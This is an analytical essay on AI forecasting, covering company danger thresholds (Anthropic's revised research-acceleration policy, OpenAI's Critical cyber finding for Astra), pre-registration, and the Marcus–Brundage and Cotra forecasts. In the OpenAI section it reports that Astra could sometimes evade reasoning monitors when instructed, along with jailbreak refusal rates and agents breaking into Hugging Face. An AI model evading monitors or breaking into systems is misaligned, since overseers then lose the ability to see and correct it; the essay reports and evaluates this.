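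Even that small shift is about how fast AI progresses, not whether it will kill everyone. Christiano also takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, and an optimist who expected rapid progress could have given a gold medal a higher probability than either of them did. A remark on the LessWrong page of Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, calls the bet weak and unrelated to the danger, though it praises Christiano for being so willing to bet. It also says that an attempt to agree on a bet with Soares "went nowhere".

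Yudkowsky and Christiano's long debate produced one result of this strength. Seven such results, if independent and all favouring the same view, would raise someone's belief in that view from 50% to about 99%.

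## AI companies' danger thresholds and their revisions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for what they will do if their models become dangerous. The rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Each threshold is a warning indicator that the company announces in advance, along with its response. Katja Grace pointed out that fire alarms work the same way. However, a company can rewrite its rules later.

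### The parts of a threshold

An if-then commitment needs a description of the dangerous ability, a test for it, a list of safeguards that must follow, and someone to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

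| Part | Anthropic, for AI research | OpenAI, for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI greatly speeds up AI research | A model can attack well-protected systems on its own |
| Evaluation | Research tasks, staff surveys, measures of overall progress | Benchmarks and assessments by experts |
| Safeguard | Until 2026, adequate protections or no further training | Strong protections during development and before release |
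| Decision-maker | The company | The company |

The last row is the weakest part of both schemes. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The trust had not used this power for the August report (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

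### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that does AI research because each model could help build a stronger one, faster than people can test the results. The company has reworded its threshold for this ability, as its log of policy changes and later reports show.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating entry-level AI research or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", treated together |
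| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that "progress" means what AI can do overall, not how productive researchers are |
| July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part |

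Effective scaling means, roughly, the combined growth of computing power and of methods that make better use of it.

The biggest change is to the test based on an entry-level researcher. In the July 2026 version, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the corresponding test is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which is much harder than doing a beginner's job. Anthropic made the change when the old test was becoming difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

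The two readings of the threshold give very different results, although Anthropic says that the April clarification did not significantly change the policy. In autumn 2026, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, while outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If the threshold had meant productivity, and Anthropic had believed its staff, it would have been crossed long before November. There are good reasons to doubt the staff's reports. A commenter on wunan's shortform, a series of LessWrong posts, cites a study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work.

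The new baseline also raises the threshold. Suppose AI capability rose by 10 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and by 15 points a year in the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much with research. Version 3.0 would then require 20 points a year, and the July version 30. The stricter baseline has a sensible purpose. Human researchers can also speed up progress, and a comparison with a slow period could lead evaluators to credit AI with those gains.

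### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It required Anthropic to pause if a model passed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, a pledge that Version 3.0 dropped.

Anthropic mainly argued that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage, along with a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It had always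 had that freedom, and the pledge was valuable because it made pausing an obligation.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, responded to the complaints he expected in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was firmer. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

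The critic and Karnofsky can both be right, since a written policy can permit revision while employees describe it as binding. Anyone who relied on the pledge had to predict both whether a model would become dangerous and whether Anthropic would keep the pledge until then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and he still says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also an if-then commitment, but its condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. He names no evaluation that would change those beliefs, so outsiders could never show that Anthropic should already have stopped.

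### How the doubling threshold fired

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim.

The public version of Anthropic's next report, which covered the period up to 15 July, put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public figure was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to 2. In its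 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks measuring how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so even an evaluator with access to a company's private data could not measure progress precisely enough to tell whether it had passed the threshold.

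The baselines do not match exactly either. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, while the July policy compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, still concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

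The requirement that AI be responsible for the acceleration is even harder to check. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic attributed a jump in ability with its Claude Mythos model to human research. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. By October, METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would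 give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

On 2 November, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it said that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced in the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

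These two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Including expected acceleration makes sense because if progress doubled in speed on 1 January, it would take until December to observe two years' worth of it, and by then the company might have trained several more models. But a threshold that can be met by an expectation is only as checkable as the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. If the next models are ordinary, nobody outside the company will be able to say that the forecast was wrong. Anthropic could have made the forecast checkable by naming a score on its benchmark index and a date.

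Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop further training if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the current policy, it plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and do more security research and alignment tests. It also planned to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards better than outside hackers competing for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic treats stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

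In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He presented the 14-day wait and the delay to Anthropic's next model as first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. Both steps may have been a response to the threshold, but the policy had not promised them, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have taken them anyway.

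### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's rules have two relevant levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI worded identically in its announcements of August and September 2026:

- With no human help, it can find and build working attacks, from minor to severe, on many well-protected critical systems in actual use. The attacks must be zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers.
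- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | Released it with extra cyber safeguards |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical for Astra | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
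| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers |
| 3 September | The same | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI announced the August finding the morning after reaching it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

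OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the September finding. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

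OpenAI could have used the wording of the definition to avoid declaring Critical. The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from a browser, its components and an operating system. It also requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI says only that nobody has to guide Astra through each step. OpenAI still declared Critical, although doing so meant stronger safeguards, delays and refusals that would annoy some customers. These drawbacks make the finding more credible than one that would have let the company carry on as before, though a reputation for having the most powerful model may also be good for business.

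OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model at the Critical level if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards did so 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical for the model. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another layer of protection, such as the separate programs that check what the model is doing, would have had to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

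One of those layers had also become less reliable. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. It also reported that Astra was less likely to break safety rules. Whether that makes up for the less reliable monitoring is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI did not publish in advance how unreliable monitoring could become before it would refuse to release a Critical model.

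### What "cannot rule out" tells an outsider

A "cannot rule out" threshold is met when testers don't find enough evidence that a model is safe, whereas an ordinary indicator requires evidence of danger. Testers may lack evidence of safety because the model is dangerous or because their tests are poor.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are over a danger threshold. If testers flag a model only when they can demonstrate the dangerous ability, they flag 12 of those 20 and, by mistake, 4 of the other 80. If they flag every model unless they can rule the ability out, they flag 19 of the 20, but also 32 of the other 80 because they cannot prove that those are safe.

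| Rule | Models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is over | Chance that an unflagged model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the ability | 16 | 75% | 10% |
| Rule the ability out | 51 | 37% | 2% |

The second rule misses one dangerous model, compared with eight for the first, which is a good reason to use it when a mistake could be catastrophic. But its likelihood ratio for firing is only about 2.4, compared with 12 for the first rule, so its firing is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. An outsider learns much more when the second rule does not fire.

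The rule becomes less informative as models approach the maximum scores on the tests. According to wunan's shortform, Anthropic reported in one of its safety documents that scores on all its tests of AI research skill were close to the maximum. When every strong model gets nearly full marks, testers cannot rule out danger for any of them, so the rule takes effect whether or not a model is dangerous.

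OpenAI's August finding was stronger than the phrase suggests because it rested partly on high scores and expert assessments. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Its later announcements included no similar confirmation for the model covered by the February precaution, and in September the company still described that model as one it had "treated as" High.

In its statement about Claude Opus 4.6 that same February, Anthropic said it was finding it hard to rule out that the model had reached the entry-level threshold. OpenAI was also unsure whether its new model had reached High. OpenAI acted as if its threshold had been reached, while Anthropic determined that its own had not, although it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A count of the thresholds treated as reached would make OpenAI's model look closer to being dangerous, but the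 companies differed mainly in where they placed the burden of proof.

### Do thresholds soften as models approach them?

Critics say these revisions tend to come when models are close to the thresholds. Anthropic stopped using the entry-level test just as it was becoming hard to say that models failed it, and withdrew its pause pledge before reaching a threshold that would have required it to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) treats the new version as a breach of trust and asks how much Anthropic had gained from people who relied on the old promises. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August, as Astra neared the Critical level.

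The companies reply that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure such abilities. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first policy used placeholder tasks to test whether a model could work independently. It also required a safety margin, so that tests would show in advance whether scaling a model up sixfold would make it dangerous. After a year Anthropic abandoned the margin because its methods could not predict that far ahead. It also lengthened the required interval between tests from three months to six, soon after breaking the rule by finishing one round three days late. The breach is public because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic logs its changes and gives reasons for most of them. It has published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but its list of versions links to none for the complete rewrite in version 3.0.

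The three questions about moving the goalposts give different answers for different revisions.

| Revision | Did anyone name the flaw first? | Would the reason apply whoever had passed? | Did the company still score the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic splits the research threshold, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic replaces the entry-level test, February 2026 | Yes, two weeks earlier | Yes | Not in its log of changes |
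| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause, February 2026 | Yes, in the original policy | Yes, but it applied equally in 2023 | No |
| Anthropic defines "progress", April 2026 | Yes, its readers did | Yes | The rule had only been unclear |
| Anthropic changes the baseline, July 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI starts rewriting its framework, August 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes, for Astra |

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the hardest revision to defend. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and the warning that Karnofsky cites shows it knew they might not follow. By 2026, its models had become stronger and its rivals had not made the same promise. The lack of matching promises is a real reason for the withdrawal, and Anthropic had named it in advance. But the pledge would only matter when models became dangerous and competitors carried on, and Anthropic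 withdrew it as those circumstances approached.

Replacing the entry-level test is easier to defend, because a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use. The weakness is that Anthropic does not say in its log of changes, which runs to May 2026, whether any later model would have crossed the old threshold. By September the company was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development, so it is reasonable to suspect that a later model would have crossed it.

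OpenAI did best on scoring, because it applied its existing definition to Astra and declared that the model met it, even though it had already decided to rewrite its framework. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described new requirements, such as written arguments that a system is safe enough to move to the next stage, and said that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. For that model at least, the rules seem to have become stricter as the danger grew.

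Anthropic may soon revise its policy again. In its November filing, it said it was considering changes to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing, with each new model, whether the model crosses each threshold the company has ever used. This would take a page or two, and the company could still argue that some of the old thresholds were bad.

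## A bet and a one-year forecast written down in advance

AI companies write and apply their own danger thresholds, and can revise them. Medical researchers and psychologists once had similar freedom to decide what counted as a successful experiment after seeing the data. Both fields now limit this through pre-registration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before they have results. People who make predictions about AI can do the same, and a few have tried.

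### What pre-registration changed in medicine and psychology

Before a drug trial starts, the researchers publicly register its primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Otherwise they could measure twenty things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and report whichever looked best. If a drug did nothing and each measurement had an independent 5% chance of falsely suggesting a benefit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty did.

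The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, 2022). Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. New drugs are unlikely to have become that much worse, so some of the earlier successes were probably chance results that researchers picked out afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because later drugs also had to improve on better standard care.

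Researchers can still change a registered outcome. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that they did so in many trials that had already started, and that these changes were associated with significant results. But the registry keeps the earlier entries, so outsiders can find the changes.

Psychologists became more interested in pre-registration after a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem in 2011 that seemed to show people sensing the future. *Study preregistration* explains that his methods resembled those of many ordinary psychology studies, and if they could produce evidence of precognition, they could produce evidence of almost anything. The share of positive results in psychology journals was also suspiciously high, at more than 90%. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* puts the average study's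 chance of detecting even a large effect at only 78%, so honest reporting would have produced more negative results even if every hypothesis had been true.

A registered report is a stricter form of pre-registration in which a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap.

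The evidence for posting a plan alone is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* describes three earlier comparisons in which preregistered studies had fewer positive results, but its own comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones found no such difference. The journal's promise to publish may therefore matter more than the plan. The equivalent for an AI forecast is a commitment to publish its score even if the score is poor.

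*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports, whose plans were fixed in advance, with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative, which is evidence against the worry that fixing a plan in advance makes research unimaginative.

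### What to write down about an AI indicator

Anyone proposing an AI indicator should record seven things before the result is known:

- the event, in words that opponents would apply in the same way
- the date by which it must happen
- the magnitude, if it has one
- the data source that will show whether it happened
- the judge who will decide
- the probability
- what each outcome would change, including the outcome in which nothing happens

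Even careful forecasters leave some of these out. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of forecasts for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the review does not define AGI. Benaich otherwise has good habits. He scored the previous year's ten forecasts as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he counts a forecast as right only if every condition in it comes true, not just the easiest. But without a definition, he will have to decide what "AGI 2027" meant after seeing the models of 2027.

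A forecast about a well-defined event can't be checked if nobody measures the event. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author asked an AI forecasting program whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The program gave a 7% chance, with the caveat that the country has no routine count of colds, so there might be no way to tell.

Stating a probability can expose a mistake even before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers to answer questions about the future of AI with ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and conflicting that no result could make more than half of them right.

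The following table applies the list to a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, and to ten forecasts by Ajeya Cotra.

| | Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Cotra, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks | AI can do each of ten tasks |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2026 |
| Magnitude | Stated for some tasks, such as 10,000 lines of code | Stated for some tasks, such as 20 party guests |
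| Data source | None | None |
| Judge | A panel, not yet named | Cotra, relying on expert friends where a test is impractical |
| Probability | At least 91% implied for Brundage, none for Marcus | About 80% for five tasks, about 20% for the others |
| What each outcome would change | Stated for success only | Not stated |

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI two months before the bet and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI can do eight of the tasks by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier essays but left out anything that needed a robot. In shortened form, the AI must be able to:

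1. follow an unseen film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it
2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making up facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
6. reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert
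7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average. If he thought the tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, he would need to be about 89% sure of each, including the Nobel-caliber discovery. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. At those odds, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

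These figures depend on counting money that goes to the other man's charity as lost. But both men pledged to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result changes only who chooses the charity. That makes the bet weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than if he stood to lose the money himself. It is even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he would have had reason to accept these odds at any probability of losing below 91%. The terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from them.

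The vaguest tasks could easily decide the bet. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs at least one success among the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries even if AI manages everything else. "Pulitzer-caliber" isn't a measurable standard, because a few people choose the winners each year and many excellent books never win. The judges could set a better test for the screenplays by mixing them with Oscar nominees and asking experienced readers to rank them all without knowing which ones AI wrote. Discoveries are harder to judge quickly, because Nobel committees often wait decades to see which findings mattered, while the bet's terms suggest that the judges might take months.

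Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose the judges together, but did not name any or say what would happen if they could not agree. The later they choose, the easier it will be for each man to guess how a candidate would vote. The judges will also have broad discretion, including in deciding whether the successful systems are general enough. The terms rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task.

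Another clause requires only that a task be technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Brundage therefore doesn't lose a task just because no company had a reason to attempt it. This avoids the problem Metaculus has with its old Atari game, where forecasters may be waiting for someone to bother trying. But it means the judges may have to decide what someone could have done, rather than check what happened. If nobody has written the 10,000 lines of code by the deadline, they will have to decide whether a ten-week effort would have succeeded.

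The mathematics task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Litt and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the task, agreed that the AI should convert 20 papers from different areas. The papers may use only results that are already in computer-checkable libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. This change looks fair because it fixed a flaw that someone had pointed out and made the test more specific. But the limit on extra reading is still listed as "TBA", and the AI must succeed on all 20 papers, so a system with a 95% chance of success on each paper, independently, would pass only 36% of the time.

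### Marcus's count in September 2026

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, "No AI to date has succeeded on any" of the ten tasks. He wrote this on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. He called the post very tentative and complained that sceptics had not been given early access, so his remark was not a test of Astra. His standard was also stricter than the bet's, because he counted only successes he knew about, while the judges must also count feasible tasks that nobody has tried.

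The video game task is the strongest candidate for a success, because Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. The dispute over which harness gives the fair score matters less here, because the bet permits some tailoring and Astra could keep its memory software. However, these games are closed and follow fixed rules, so success at them does not establish success at "almost any" video game. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June, but agents built for the card game *Slay the Spire* won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 at a harder one. A lenient judge might count the six wins as mastery of the basics.

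The strongest evidence for the discovery and proof tasks comes from mathematics. By August 2026, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* notes that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems in October. The judges would have to decide whether any of these results was paradigm-shifting, and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as Nobel-caliber science. The checked proofs suggest that AI can produce proofs in the required form, but the proof task is to convert 20 papers written by other people into that form.

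There is much less evidence on the professional tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at the legal software company Harvey praised Astra for spotting unsupported assumptions in legal work. He was a business partner speaking at a product launch, and he did not say whether Astra's briefs ever cited made-up cases. Mowshowitz reports that the amount of code written at Anthropic is growing exponentially, but that is not evidence that any 10,000 lines of it are free of bugs. The same newsletter says that AI "still needs work" on writing, which makes a Pulitzer-caliber book or an Oscar-caliber screenplay look unlikely for now.

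The film, novel and obituary tasks require reliability, so a few impressive examples would not settle them. Someone would have to choose new films, novels and people to write about, then count the errors. In January 2025, Metaculus users forecast a 99% chance that AI would manage the novel task before 2030, but this does not show that AI has done it. Marcus's statement that he knew of no success is also poor evidence that success was impossible. OpenAI released another version of Astra in November, and the bet still has a year to run.

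Marcus and Brundage said that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but not what a smaller number would mean. If AI completed seven tasks but failed to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery, Marcus would win, even though, as Forrester objected, such tasks are beyond most people too. The number of tasks completed will therefore be more informative than who wins.

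### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra published a set of forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, all due at 11:59 p.m. on 31 December. She began by scoring her forecasts for 2025. She had overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark and underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the figure was $30.5 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating practical use. She felt she had made the usual errors in earlier years, but could not check because she had not written those predictions down.

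The revenue error may partly have come from the data, since a source named in advance can still be wrong. The survey she used put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, while a friend of hers found a figure nearer $6.4 billion. She had multiplied the starting figure to get her forecast, so if that figure was too low, the forecast would have been too low as well.

Several of her forecasts for 2026 also named a data source. For example, she predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's December poll, up from 1% a year earlier. Her median forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, was 24 hours. She warned that METR would need new tasks to measure that accurately. By early March, the forecast already looked too low to her, but the measure stops working at high values,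 so she cannot use it to find out by how much.

She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her review of the tasks' status on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (about 80%) | Status in August | Harder task (about 20%) | Status in August |
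|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Not quite done | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a story in which the player makes choices | Probably done | Make a game as good as the best of its kind | Not done |
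| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

The Olympiad result was the clearest. Every model had failed the hardest problem in 2025, but several systems got full marks in July 2026. The *Pokémon* result was also convincing, though Cotra judged it partly by comparing Fable's 50 hours with her guess at how long a ten-year-old would take.

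Her August review changed the wording of one task. The January version required the AI to match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*, but the review specified a top player who had practised for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. The change didn't affect the result, because the agents fell well short of both standards, but she could have avoided it by copying the original text.

### How ambiguity changes the score

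Three of the ten results were open to argument: the party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper. If only *Pokémon* and the Olympiad count as done, each of those forecasts adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total. The three unfinished easier tasks add 0.64 each, and the five unfinished harder ones add 0.04 each. The total is 2.2, so the average Brier score is 0.22. If all three doubtful tasks also count as done, the average falls to 0.16.

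| Doubtful tasks counted as done | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.16 |
| The party and the visual novel | 0.10 |
| The mathematics paper | 0.28 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Whether Cotra did better than that depends on how she settles three arguments about wording. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% forecasts are accurate should expect to score 0.16 on average.

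All these scores are provisional, because Cotra reviewed the tasks in August, with four and a half months left in the year, and the number completed could still rise but not fall. She thought the four-minute video was on track. If it arrived in time and all three doubtful tasks also counted, her score would improve from 0.16 to 0.10. If AI also made the festival film, the score would return to 0.16.

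She also concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This conclusion also depends on the doubtful cases. If each unfinished task was equally likely to be completed on any day of the year, her probabilities imply between three and four successes by 13 August. AI would be behind that schedule with two successes and ahead of it with five. If success became more likely as models improved during the year, we would expect fewer successes by August, and even two might be on time.

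Cotra did not say in January what she would conclude from faster or slower progress. In August, she wrote that she was still working out what the results meant for her bigger forecasts, such as a 10% chance that AI would nearly fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She did not think she should raise these probabilities automatically. She may be right, but her reasons would be easier to trust if she had given them before she knew the results.

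Those small probabilities are still more useful than a vague warning because they show that she did not expect anything so extreme to happen in 2026. A quiet year would therefore not refute her view or do much to confirm it.

### "Beaten in spirit"

The prediction about the mathematics paper was ambiguous because Cotra had specified a publishable paper but was mostly thinking about the mathematics. AI had solved open problems, but several people told her it could not explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She felt the prediction had been "beaten in spirit" but admitted that AI might still be unable to write such a paper at the end of the year.

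The political experts Tetlock studied usually reinterpreted results in their own favour. Cotra's reading made her score worse, because she had given the paper only a 20% chance. But it also supported her broader warning that AI was advancing faster than people were prepared for.

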